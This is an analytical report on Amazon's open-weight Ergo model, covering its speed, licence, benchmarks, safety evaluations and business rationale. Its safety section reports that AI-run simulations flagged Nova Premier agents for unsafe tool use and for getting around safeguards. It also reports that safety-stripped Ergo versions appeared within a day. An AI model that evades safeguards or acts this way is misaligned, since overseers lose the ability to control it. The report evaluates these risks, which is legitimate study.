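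At half a byte each, the 55 billion parameters in Ergo's figures take up 27.5 gigabytes. Reading them once per token would require moving 11 terabytes per second at 400 tokens per second, and about 60 terabytes per second at 2,200. Hosts can reduce these amounts by having a smaller model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them together, but memory speed still matters a great deal.

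Trainium3SR uses different hardware for each stage, as Dotson explained in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (2026). The existing Trainium3 chip handles prefill, and a second chip then generates the answer using static random-access memory (SRAM) built into it. Most AI chips keep a model's parameters in separate memory beside the processor, so the data has to travel between the two. According to the headline of LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026), the new memory is 58 times faster. Ergo's output is only about five times faster, which is unsurprising because other parts of the work, such as communication between chips, also take time.

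SRAM takes up much more chip space than ordinary memory for the same amount of data, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. This may be one reason Amazon calls the fast version, Ergo Turbo, a limited preview. DeSantis said in his re:Invent speech that Amazon would add capacity in the new year and adapt other models to the system, including its partners' models.

The customer gets the same model either way, since AWS told Gillin that Turbo changes neither the model nor its results. Dotson reported that comparable models generally generate fewer than 200 tokens per second, so even standard Ergo is quick. For a task that requires 100,000 tokens of output, the generating time would be:

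| System | Tokens per second | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A comparable model | 200 | 500 seconds |
| Ergo on Trainium3 | 400 | 250 seconds |
| Ergo on Trainium3SR | 2,200 | 45 seconds |

The last row uses Turbo's peak speed, which a customer may not always get. An agent also spends time running tests and waiting for other programs, which Turbo doesn't speed up. If a job needed 250 seconds for writing code and 350 seconds for everything else, it would take ten minutes on standard Ergo and about six and a half on Turbo. Turbo would help most when the work is nearly all writing or when a person is waiting for each reply.

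On Bedrock, those 100,000 tokens of output cost 30 cents. DeSantis said the standard price of $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens was not a promotion and would stay until Amazon could lower it. EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights* (2026) reported that Amazon would announce Turbo's price separately, so it isn't yet possible to tell how much the extra speed is worth.

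### What the licence allows

Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo and publishes it with the weights as *LICENSE.md*. Anyone may use the model commercially, fine-tune it, build it into a product, and share or sell copies free of charge, as long as each copy includes the licence. According to KIberblick, users don't have to credit Amazon.

The main commercial restriction is on hosting. A company that sells access to Ergo, for example through an API, needs a separate agreement with Amazon once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* confirms that the limit counts the whole corporate group's revenue, not just what it earns from Ergo. A telecoms company with revenue above $20 million would therefore need an agreement even if it sold only a little Ergo access. A software company of any size that used Ergo for support chat in its own product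 would not need one.

This gives Amazon some control over its competitors. Customers can already choose among several hosts, and small hosts are free to charge less than Amazon until they grow. But any large cloud company must agree on terms with Amazon to offer the model, which Amazon also sells on Bedrock.

An acceptable use policy also prohibits fraud, attacks on other people's computer systems, and deliberately disabling the model's safeguards. Modified versions without those safeguards appeared on Hugging Face within a day, and anyone who uses them breaks the licence. For decisions about credit, medicine, employment or legal matters, Amazon requires human oversight, testing and a notice to users. It has not designed or tested Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, so a company that builds a system for such a use does so at its own risk.

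These rules are why Ergo is open-weight but not open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition, does not accept licences that exclude particular kinds of user or use. MIT is a common licence that meets the definition:

| | Ergo's licence | MIT licence |
|---|---|---|
| Use in a commercial product | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change the model and sell copies | Allowed, with the licence included | Allowed, with the licence included |
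| Sell hosted access | Separate agreement above $20 million in group revenue | Allowed |
| Remove safeguards | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Use for decisions about credit or jobs | Allowed with human oversight, testing and notices | Allowed |

The licence also prohibits attempts to reconstruct Ergo's training data. KIberblick found no rule on whether customers may use Ergo's answers to train other models, so it is unclear whether a company may use Ergo as a teacher for distillation. The licence doesn't specify which country's law applies, so a company planning a major product may want legal advice first.

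### How Ergo compares with what people expected in July

In July, Business Insider's sources described one new frontier model, and Amazon released only one. The three downloads are the same model at different levels of precision, and Turbo runs it on different hardware. Whether Ergo is a frontier model is more debatable, since DeSantis told the re:Invent audience that it was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models, though he thought it was close.

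Ergo's open weights are a bigger change from Nova than its new name. Nova Forge customers paid $100,000 a year to train a version that ran only on AWS. Customers can train their own version of Ergo for the cost of the computing and run it outside AWS, but they don't get Amazon's training data to mix in.

Ergo is also narrower than the single adaptable model that DeSantis described in early 2026. Amazon could fine-tune Ergo to write product descriptions or plan warehouse work, but it handles only text, so it cannot process an Alexa customer's speech or a product photograph. Amazon still needs Nova 2.5 Sonic and the remaining multimodal Nova models for those tasks.

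## How does Ergo compare with other models?

Ergo is the strongest US open-weight model for programming and agent work, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beats it on most public tests. Ergo outperforms the previous generation of closed models and comes close to the newest ones on some tests, but on the hardest programming and science tasks it scores less than half as high as the best of them. An independent comparison found it about six months behind the leading closed models. In Amazon's own tests, Ergo works faster than Kimi and costs slightly less.

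### What the tests measure

Amazon published Ergo's scores on 12 tests when it released the model. Most of the tests require the model to do a whole job. Typically, an agent program lets the model read files, run commands and edit code on an isolated computer, and another program checks the work when the model stops. The usual measure, pass@1, is the share of tasks the model completes on its first attempt.

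DeepSWE and FrontierSWE v2 both test software engineering, but FrontierSWE is much harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 69.2% of the DeepSWE tasks but scored only 9.3 on FrontierSWE. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the agent works by typing commands. AutomationBench-AA and GDPval-AA cover professional work. GDPval-AA gives a model realistic work tasks, internet access and a command line, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*.

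FMR-Bench is Amazon's private test, named after the team that built Ergo. It has three parts: AI SWE covers software engineering, Ultra Long Horizon covers very long tasks, and Code Quality grades the model's code against a list of criteria.

These are the results for Ergo, three open-weight rivals and three new closed models. A dagger (†) marks a score from an independently run public leaderboard. Amazon ran all the other tests itself.

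| | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM 5.3 | Inkling 2 Small | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMR-Bench: AI SWE | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 51.3 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| FMR-Bench: Ultra Long Horizon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 6.0 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |
| FMR-Bench: Code Quality | 32.1 | 28.1 | 19.7 | 26.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 | 45.2 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
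| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 30.2† | 25.9† | 69.9† | 62.3† | 65.5† |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 12.9 | 65.2† | 65.2† | 58.3 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 24.1 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 63.5† | 68.8 | 54.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7† | 2.9 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| FrontierML | 24.5 | 29.6† | 19.6† | 8.8 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 42.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0† | 73.3† | 62.2† | 45.6† | 76.4† | 69.5† | 68.5† |
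| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 84.4 | 90.8 | 87.5 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 (Elo rating) | 1615† | 1672† | 1498† | 1527† | 1783† | 1797† | 1570† |

Only two of Ergo's 12 scores come from public leaderboards, and both are for professional work. Every coding score for Ergo is Amazon's own.

### First or second on seven coding tests

Amazon claims that Ergo ranks first or second on all seven of its coding tests among the open-weight models it compared. The claim is correct. Ergo ranks first on the three tests that make up FMR-Bench, but on the four public tests it is first only on FrontierSWE and second to Kimi on the other three.

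Ergo's lead over GLM 5.3 on FrontierSWE is also small, at 1.3 points. The comparison is between Amazon's own run of Ergo and a leaderboard score for GLM, and different agent software or more computing power can easily produce a larger gap. Nova 2 Pro's score for fixing software faults rose by 8.5 points when Amazon used its own agent software and extra computing power.

Ergo came second to Kimi by 0.6 points on ProgramBench, 3.7 on DeepSWE and 17.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi completed 37% more tasks than Ergo.

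However, Amazon could have made a broader claim. Ergo was also second among the open-weight models on both science and machine learning tests and on two of the three tests of professional work. The only exception was GDPval-AA, where five open-weight models beat it: Kimi, Inkling 2 Small, GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark Open.

That result is less damaging to Ergo than it looks. Mistral's model was half a point ahead, and Muse Spark Open only a tenth of a point. The test also probably isn't good at separating strong models, since Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, scored lower than Ergo and came tenth of 13.

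Amazon's claim to lead the US open-weight models on all seven coding tests is much more secure. The closest US rival was usually Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines Lab, and Ergo beat it by 5.5 to 33.3 points. However, Inkling uses 17 billion parameters per token to Ergo's 55 billion, so it needs less than a third of the computation.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra did far worse. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had rated it well ahead of other US open-weight models, but in Amazon's tests it scored 3.7 on DeepSWE and zero on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also scored only 3.0 on the independent AutomationBench-AA leaderboard, so the low scores seem to reflect a weakness at agent work rather than a bad setup by Amazon.

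Amazon's choice of models also affects the comparison. It includes seven open-weight rivals but none from DeepSeek or MiniMax, two Chinese companies with well-known open-weight models. Amazon's summary charts also omit Claude Fable 5.2, which appears in the full table. In the charts, Ergo ranks second on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA and fourth on Terminal-Bench Science. It would rank one place lower on each if Fable 5.2 were included.

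### Is Ergo close to the best closed models?

Results on DeepSWE support DeSantis's view that Ergo is close to the latest closed models. Ergo scored 74.2, one point below Fable 5.2 and about three points above Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The AutomationBench-AA scores, which are independent, also support his view.

Ergo trailed all three of the new closed models on eight of the 12 tests. On five of them, it scored less than half as much as the best of the three. The widest gap was on Ultra Long Horizon, where Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and Ergo scored 20.5.

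Part of the explanation may be that small failure rates add up over a long task, as they do over a series of Nova Act workflows. Suppose one agent gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, and neither can recover from a mistake. Their chances of finishing a task would be:

| Reliability per step | Task with 10 steps | Task with 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 97% | 74% | 22% |

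The two agents have fairly similar success rates on the short task, but the first succeeds almost three times as often on the long one. This comparison is rough because real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes. Still, it shows how a model could nearly match its rivals on DeepSWE and fall far behind on longer work.

Briefcase-AA gives a result in between. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one competitor beats another. If the ratings follow the usual scale, a model rated *d* points below its rival should win this share of comparisons:

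1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Ergo is rated 182 points below Opus 5.5, so graders should prefer Ergo's work to Opus 5.5's about 26% of the time. They should prefer it to Kimi's about 42% of the time. Ergo is rated higher than GPT-6 Astra, and graders should prefer Ergo's work to Astra's about 56% of the time.

DeSantis also said that Ergo was "ahead of the best models from just a few months ago", Gillin reported. Amazon's evidence is a comparison with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which it calls the previous generation. Ergo beat both on 11 of the 12 tests, though it led Opus 4.8 by only 0.3 points on FrontierSWE. The exception was again GDPval-AA, where Opus 4.8 led by 0.3 points. Ergo is clearly better than these two models overall, but they were not the best models available a few months before its release. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 by June and Fable 5.1 by September, and Amazon's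 comparison includes neither.

Amazon's comparison also leaves out some of the newest closed models. Amazon tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rather than the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranks just behind Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis' comparison, and it didn't include any Google models. "Close" therefore fairly describes Ergo on moderately difficult coding and some office work, but not on long or very hard tasks.

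### Amazon's private test

Amazon took FMR-Bench's tasks from its own businesses and argues that they are the most objective measure of how Ergo will perform for customers. There is a good case for such a test because public test questions can end up in training data. FMR-Bench comes close to the complete secrecy Prasad wanted in 2025, for both Ergo and its rivals. Its tasks are also real commercial work, the kind customers care about.

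Outsiders cannot run FMR-Bench, inspect its tasks or check its grading. Even with the tasks kept out of training, the test could favour Ergo. If Amazon trained Ergo on other code from the same businesses, its training would have covered their tools and habits. Amazon's engineers may also have used the test to choose between versions of Ergo, and the highest score tends to overstate a model's ability because some of it is luck. For Code Quality, if Amazon both trains the model and decides what good code looks like, Ergo may simply have learned Amazon's preferences.

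The results give some reason to suspect that Ergo had an advantage on FMR-Bench, which is private. Ergo beat Kimi on all three parts of it, by between 4.0 and 7.4 points, while Kimi won eight of the nine public tests. If Ergo's four wins had fallen at random among the 12 tests, they would have included all three private ones only about 2% of the time. However, the three parts come from the same source and probably reward similar skills, so winning all of them is less surprising than winning three unrelated tests would be.

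Two explanations are plausible. FMR-Bench may suit Ergo, or Kimi's public scores may be too high because Moonshot trained the model on similar problems. Amazon's results can't show which is right, and both could be true.

FMR-Bench doesn't favor Ergo, at least in comparisons with closed models. In FMR-Bench, Opus 5.5 beat Ergo by almost 20 points on AI SWE, even though Ergo had scored higher on DeepSWE. Amazon had strong commercial reasons to hide that result, so publishing it makes the benchmark more credible.

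### Speed and cost against Kimi

Amazon also measured how long each model took on AI SWE and what it cost:

| | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 14.3 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost per task | $1.41 | $1.58 |
| Tasks completed | 65.4% | 58.6% |
| Cost per completed task | $2.16 | $2.70 |

The last row divides the average cost by the share of tasks completed. Amazon describes Ergo as 50% faster and about 10% cheaper. Ergo takes 34% less time per task, so it gets through 1.52 times as many tasks in the same period, and it costs 11% less. Both of Amazon's figures are therefore about right, if "50% faster" refers to the number of tasks in a given period.

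*Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reports a larger claim from Amazon, that Ergo is twice as fast as comparable models. AI SWE doesn't support a twofold lead over Kimi. Amazon may be referring to output speed, where Ergo's advertised lead over comparable models is about that large.

Amazon's figures understate Ergo's advantage on this test because failed attempts also cost money. Ergo was 20% cheaper per completed task. But that saving depends on Ergo succeeding more often, which it did on Amazon's private test and not on most public ones. If the same costs applied to Terminal-Bench 4.0, a completed task would cost $3.05 with Ergo and $2.50 with Kimi.

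A customer choosing between the two should therefore compare them on its own tasks. Ergo is the better choice if it succeeds about as often as Kimi, especially if somebody is waiting for the result. If Kimi completes many more tasks, the 17 cents saved on each attempt won't make up for the extra failures.

### Six months behind, by an independent measure

The most useful independent comparison so far is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). It uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which scores old and new models on the same scale. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Ergo had 323.

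Raschka then converted the scores into time. For each open-weight model, he took the day its weights became public and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. The gaps at release were:

| Model | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Ergo | 175 |

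Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level in June, so Ergo was further behind at its release than any of the other four had been at theirs. It still led the US open-weight models.

The gap in days is less precise than it looks because the best closed score jumps whenever a company releases a better model. A small change in an open model's score can therefore change its gap by months. If Ergo had scored slightly higher than Fable 5, its gap could have been as much as 84 days shorter, because Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's higher score by the start of September. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

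Other estimates suggest that a six-month gap is longer than usual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla itself estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It concluded that open and closed models both work well enough on tasks of under eight hours. Many customers never give an agent a longer task, so the gap may matter little to them.

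Kimi leads Ergo in three independently run comparisons: the Progress Index, where it is 14 points ahead, AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA. Ergo could still be better at the kind of work Amazon does, but Amazon's private test is a weak basis for calling Ergo the better model overall.

For Bedrock customers who want the most capable model regardless of price, the best choice is a closed model. Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on Bedrock and GPT-6 Astra second.

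### What early users found

The Agent Arena Index uses results from people's own work instead of a fixed set of tasks. It combines users' experience with task-completion results from millions of sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). On 4 December, Ergo ranked fourth among open models and 32nd overall.

Ergo's score of 1,108 was only four points higher than Inkling 2 Small's, and Inkling was ahead in general chat. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, by contrast, Ergo scored more than three times as high as Inkling. The gap may be smaller here because users mostly bring easier tasks that both models can handle. Ergo had also been out for only three days and had been through far fewer sessions than older models, so its position could change quickly.

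Ergo did best on cost. Its median cost per task was $0.28, against $0.47 for MiniMax-M4, previously the cheapest open model by this measure. Because these figures are medians, a few very expensive tasks would hardly affect them. The result is the best independent support for Amazon's claim that Ergo is cheap to use as well as cheap per token, though it doesn't test the claim about Kimi.

An engineer in Japan tried Ergo within hours of the launch. Hashimoto (2026), in *【速報】AWSが1.1兆パラメータの怪物「Amazon Ergo」を投下！*, gave eight open-weight models on Bedrock the same 40 questions in Japanese, twice each, on facts, arithmetic, programming and following instructions. Ergo got 78 of 80 answers right and tied for third, while Kimi K3.1 got all 80. Hashimoto found no statistically significant difference between the two. The questions were also too easy to separate the best models, since Kimi could not have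 scored any higher.

In the trial, Ergo answered one Japanese question entirely in Chinese and put Korean words into another answer, a fault that an English test would miss. Amazon tags Ergo only as English, so it didn't promise Japanese support, but the fault would be a serious problem for a Japanese company using Ergo to answer its customers.

Hashimoto also measured Ergo's speed at about 290 tokens per second, including its reasoning, which is well below the 400 Amazon advertises and about the same as Kimi K3.1. If Kimi K3.1 Pro runs at a similar speed, Ergo's faster times on AI SWE would have to come from something else, such as writing fewer tokens or taking fewer steps. Bedrock sent nothing back while Ergo was reasoning, so for long texts the first words took about 12 seconds to appear.

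These short questions would cost about 6.6 times as much with Ergo as with DeepSeek V3.2, an older open-weight model, partly because Ergo's reasoning adds to its output. Customers may therefore do better to use a cheaper model for simple questions and keep Ergo for agent work.

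## What safety testing did Nova Premier and Ergo receive?

Amazon tested Nova Premier for three kinds of dangerous ability and concluded in July 2025 that it was safe to release. Its evidence was fairly strong on AI research but weaker on biological weapons, where Premier directly answered most of the questions that experts thought it should refuse. For Ergo, Amazon published a model card and an acceptable use policy, but by 5 December there was no sign of a risk evaluation like Premier's. Such an evaluation matters more for an open-weight model like Ergo, because Amazon cannot recall it or add filters to copies that other people run.

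### The three thresholds

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in 2025 as part of that year's AI summit in Paris, sets conditions for releasing the company's most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Amazon feedback on the framework during its development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies, including Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

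Amazon set a "critical capability threshold" for each of three risks:

| Risk | A model crosses the threshold if it could |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Guide a non-expert well enough to reliably produce and use such a weapon |
| Offensive cyber operations | Help a moderately skilled attacker find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them |
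| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers completely in developing models that pose severe risks |

The first two thresholds depend on "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from public research and existing tools. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift, because an attacker could read the textbook. Researchers can measure uplift by giving two groups the same task and letting only one group use the model.

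The thresholds are written descriptions, so someone has to judge whether a model has crossed one, including what counts as "reliably", and can't decide from benchmark scores alone. This is reasonable, since a high score on a knowledge test doesn't prove that a model could help anyone build a weapon. But it makes Amazon's conclusions hard for outsiders to check.

Under the framework, Amazon first uses a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the limits of what a model can do. If the model crosses a threshold, Amazon must add safeguards and test them before release. Some safeguards prevent users from accessing the dangerous ability, and others prevent people from stealing the weights or disabling the protections. If the safeguards don't work well enough, Amazon must hold the model back until it has better ones. The evaluators report any crossed threshold to the senior vice president responsible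 for the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then make the final decision, so outside reviewers can advise Amazon but not block a release.

Amazon also promised to publish information about these evaluations with each frontier model launch and to revisit the framework at least once a year. It does not appear to have published a later version, and its January 2026 evaluation of Nova 2 Lite still cited the 2025 document.

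### Premier and biological weapons

The first full evaluation under the framework was Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. The team worked for Amazon and published the paper in July, more than two months after the model went on general sale. It began with automated tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory skills. Six months later, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, reported results for the newer model and added a virology test. The scores, in per cent, were:

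| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| Chemistry knowledge (WMDP-Chem) | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Written answers about laboratory procedures (BioLP-Bench) | 10 | 23 | 24 |
| Solving problems in virology experiments (VCT) | 15 | 30 | 29 |

The Premier paper calls the model's gains over Pro on the two knowledge tests "modest but reliable", but they may be noise. Premier gained 2 points in biology and 3 in chemistry, while the margins of error for the differences are about 3 and 7 points if the two models' results are treated as independent. The improvement on written answers about laboratory procedures is much clearer, and it is more relevant to the threshold because making a weapon takes practical skill as well as facts.

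Premier scored higher on the virology test in the table than expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% even with internet access. Premier's own evaluation did not include this score, which appeared only as a comparison in the Nova 2 Lite paper. The result makes it harder to argue that Premier was safe because it knew too little, though it doesn't show that either model could guide a novice through real laboratory work.

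Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then tested Premier with 120 biology prompts. Three experts scored each answer without seeing each other's scores. Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected 18% and directly answered the other 65%, or 78 prompts. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions it should definitely not answer. The paper reports this as a 61% failure rate, which implies that about 72 of the 120 prompts carried that label.

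The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Their average risk score was 4.2 out of 10, where lower is safer. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold, but the firm had not shown that Premier met the other requirements.

That is less reassuring than the paper's main conclusion that Premier was "safe for public release". The abstract also mentions uplift studies, but the biology work it describes was a review of answers, with no comparison group working without the model. The expert review did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged the analysis was limited and promised more rigorous studies for later models.

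Amazon kept that promise with Nova 2 Lite. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants and found the model below the overall CBRN threshold. However, the model gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring of related topics. Krishna and colleagues did not publish the size of the effect, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to the threshold.

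### Cyberattacks and AI research

To test whether Premier could help with cyberattacks, Amazon gave it a set of security questions and 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Premier scored higher than Pro on the questions but solved no more of the challenges overall. Amazon's security staff also tried to get it to help write malware and find unknown flaws in software. They judged that Premier met the safety requirements because it deflected the most dangerous requests or a content filter blocked them.

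The filters make it hard to judge Premier's ability from these results. In one challenge, Premier planned a correct attack, but a filter stopped it before it could write the working code. The challenges show what a customer could do with Premier on Bedrock, but not what the model could have done without its filters.

The evidence on AI research is better because METR checked it. Premier attempted machine learning engineering tasks from RE-Bench, a public set of tests. In one task, it had to repair a language model with a corrupted component. It worked out the damaged model's true dimensions from a series of error messages, but its final submission crashed. METR reviewed the records of six tasks and found that every solution either did not work or was much worse than the reference solution, so Premier was far from being able to replace a research team.

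Amazon also put several copies of Premier into simulated workplaces, where they had to cooperate or compete on a complex project. Other AI models scored their behaviour for problems such as using tools unsafely or getting around safeguards. Over 100 rounds, they flagged 32.2% of Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Pro's. Amazon said Premier is capable of more complex interactions, which leave more room for behaviour that the scoring models might flag. That may be true, but a customer running Premier as an agent would have cared about the higher rate whatever its cause. Amazon reviewed the cases and found that none crossed a threshold, but the thresholds are so high that a model's behaviour could get noticeably worse without coming near them.

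METR saw no sabotage or strategic deception in the records it reviewed, and agreed that Premier had not crossed the AI research threshold. But Amazon had left the filters on during the simulations, so METR recommended repeating some of the tests without them in case the filters had hidden some of the model's abilities.

### What Amazon disclosed about Nova

Outsiders can judge safety tests more easily when they know how the developer built the model. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, graded what Amazon disclosed about Nova, with Premier as the flagship. The index gives a company one point for each item it discloses in enough detail. Amazon earned 4 points on the first 25 items, which cover training data and computing power.

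It got those points for describing how it acquires data, why it generates synthetic data, whose computers it uses, and, in general terms, how it processes data. The uses of synthetic data included safety testing, for which Amazon's own models wrote new variations on known attack prompts.

As in its technical report, Amazon did not disclose its main datasets or how much computing power it used for training. It also did not disclose the pay and working conditions of the people who label its data. When asked how much data it had trained on, it gave the lengths of the models' context windows, which do not measure training data. It named The New York Times as a source of licensed text but did not make clear whether there were others. It named the types of chip it used but not the number. No outside group had direct access to the training data.

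The missing information limits what anyone can conclude about risk. A model might do badly on a weapons test because Amazon removed dangerous material from its training data, or because the model was weak in general. Removing the material would probably give longer-lasting protection as models improve, but outsiders cannot tell how much Amazon relied on it. Disclosure has improved a little since then, as AWS now publishes a summary of Nova 2 Lite's training data and updated that summary on 27 July 2026.

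### What Amazon has published about Ergo's safety

Amazon put a model card for Ergo on Hugging Face, and AWS has another for Bedrock customers. The acceptable use policy is part of the licence. According to KIberblick, it prohibits fraud, hacking and disabling the safeguards, and states that Ergo is not intended for people under 18.

The policy sets rules for users and doesn't show what the model can do or how well its safeguards resist attack. The 12 benchmarks in Amazon's announcement measure how well Ergo does useful work. By 5 December there was no sign of a separate evaluation of Ergo under the framework, or of safety tests by METR, Nemesys or any other outside group.

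It is too early to conclude that Amazon skipped the tests or broke its promise to publish. Ergo had been out for only four days, and the Premier evaluation took more than two months to appear. The framework also lets Amazon publish the information in a model card instead of a separate paper. But while customers waited for Premier's results, Amazon could still change or withdraw the model, which it cannot do with Ergo.

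Premier's results can't substitute for testing Ergo, because Ergo is a much stronger programmer and agent, and those skills are directly relevant to two of the three thresholds. Amazon's benchmarks offer some reassurance about one of them. Ergo scored less than half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierML, a machine learning test, so it is unlikely to completely replace human AI researchers. None of the 12 benchmarks is specifically about cyberattacks or weapons.

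California law may also require Amazon to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report for each model it releases. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Senate Bill 53 applies these requirements to developers that use an extremely large amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amazon easily meets the revenue test, but it is unclear whether the rules cover Ergo because Amazon has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train the model.

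### Why open weights change the risk

The owner of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve the filters and shut the model down. Amazon's response to the radiological finding shows how useful this is. It strengthened the filters around Nova 2 Lite, and customers did not have to install anything. It has much less control over Ergo:

| Action | Nova Premier | Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers | Possible for every user | Possible only on Amazon's own services |
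| Fix the model itself | Possible for every user | Possible in a new version, but old copies still work |
| Withdraw the model | Possible for every user | Possible only on Amazon's own services |

Amazon can withdraw Premier because it is a closed model. Its reason for retiring Premier was apparently commercial, and six months' notice would be far too slow for a dangerous model, but Amazon could act faster in an emergency. Even after an emergency withdrawal, some of Premier's abilities would survive in the smaller models that customers had trained on its answers.

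Nothing similar is possible with Ergo, because other companies host it too and anyone can download the weights. Amazon could delete its own copy from Hugging Face and take legal action against a host that broke the licence, but it could not find every private copy, and the licence would do little to deter a criminal. The model's size is only a small obstacle, because people can rent a suitable server by the hour.

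Amazon's framework does not fit open-weight releases well. It describes runtime filters as the "first and last line of defense", but a person who runs Ergo privately can leave them out. It also requires Amazon to keep a dangerous model's weights secure, which is impossible once the company has published them. The remaining safeguard is the model's safety training, which Amazon tries to make resistant to malicious fine-tuning. However, the modified versions of Ergo that appeared within a day suggest that people can get around at least some of that training.

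The most important test for an open-weight model is the one METR recommended for Premier, with the filters turned off. Amazon should also test versions fine-tuned to remove the safety training, since a determined attacker would use those. If such a version crossed a threshold, the only reliable safeguard would be to withhold the weights.

Open weights also make this kind of testing much easier for outside researchers. METR could examine Premier only through the records and access that Amazon provided, and nobody outside the company can repeat the tests now that Amazon has retired the model. With Ergo, any well-equipped laboratory can turn off the filters, study the model's internal calculations and publish the results without asking Amazon. Other researchers can check the work years later on the same model. Outside study may find dangers that Amazon missed, but Amazon cannot recall the weights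 once they are released.

Amazon argues that open weights give users control. Customers told the company that they wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. For example, a hospital could keep patient records on its own machines, and an engineering firm could keep using a version it has tested for as long as it likes.

How much danger Ergo adds depends partly on what was already available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public a month earlier, does better on most public tests, so an attacker without Ergo could already have used a model that is at least as good at many tasks. Amazon defines uplift as help beyond existing public tools, so Kimi counts as part of the baseline. But each strong open-weight model raises that baseline, so the next developer can release something slightly more dangerous and still report little uplift. Comparing Ergo with both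 Kimi and internet search would show how much help Amazon added and how much an attacker can now get in total.

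## Does Amazon need a model of its own?

Amazon can make a lot of money from AI without a leading model of its own. In the third quarter of 2026 its cloud sales grew by 39%, mostly from renting out computing power and hosting other companies' models. The better reason to build one is to protect itself against relying on partners it doesn't control. A cheap in-house model gives Amazon and its customers an alternative. Publishing Ergo's weights can also be profitable, but only if it brings Bedrock more business than it sends to other hosts.

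### Three ways to earn from other companies' models

When a customer uses Claude on Bedrock, AWS keeps part of the price and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic also rents computing power from AWS to train and run its models. If the work runs on Trainium, Amazon's own chip, Amazon also avoids paying Nvidia for one.

These businesses are already very large. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion and an AWS operating profit of $17.8 billion, which was 63% of the company's total operating profit. The number of tokens Bedrock processed rose nearly 17-fold in a year. Andy Jassy told investors on 29 October that inference brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

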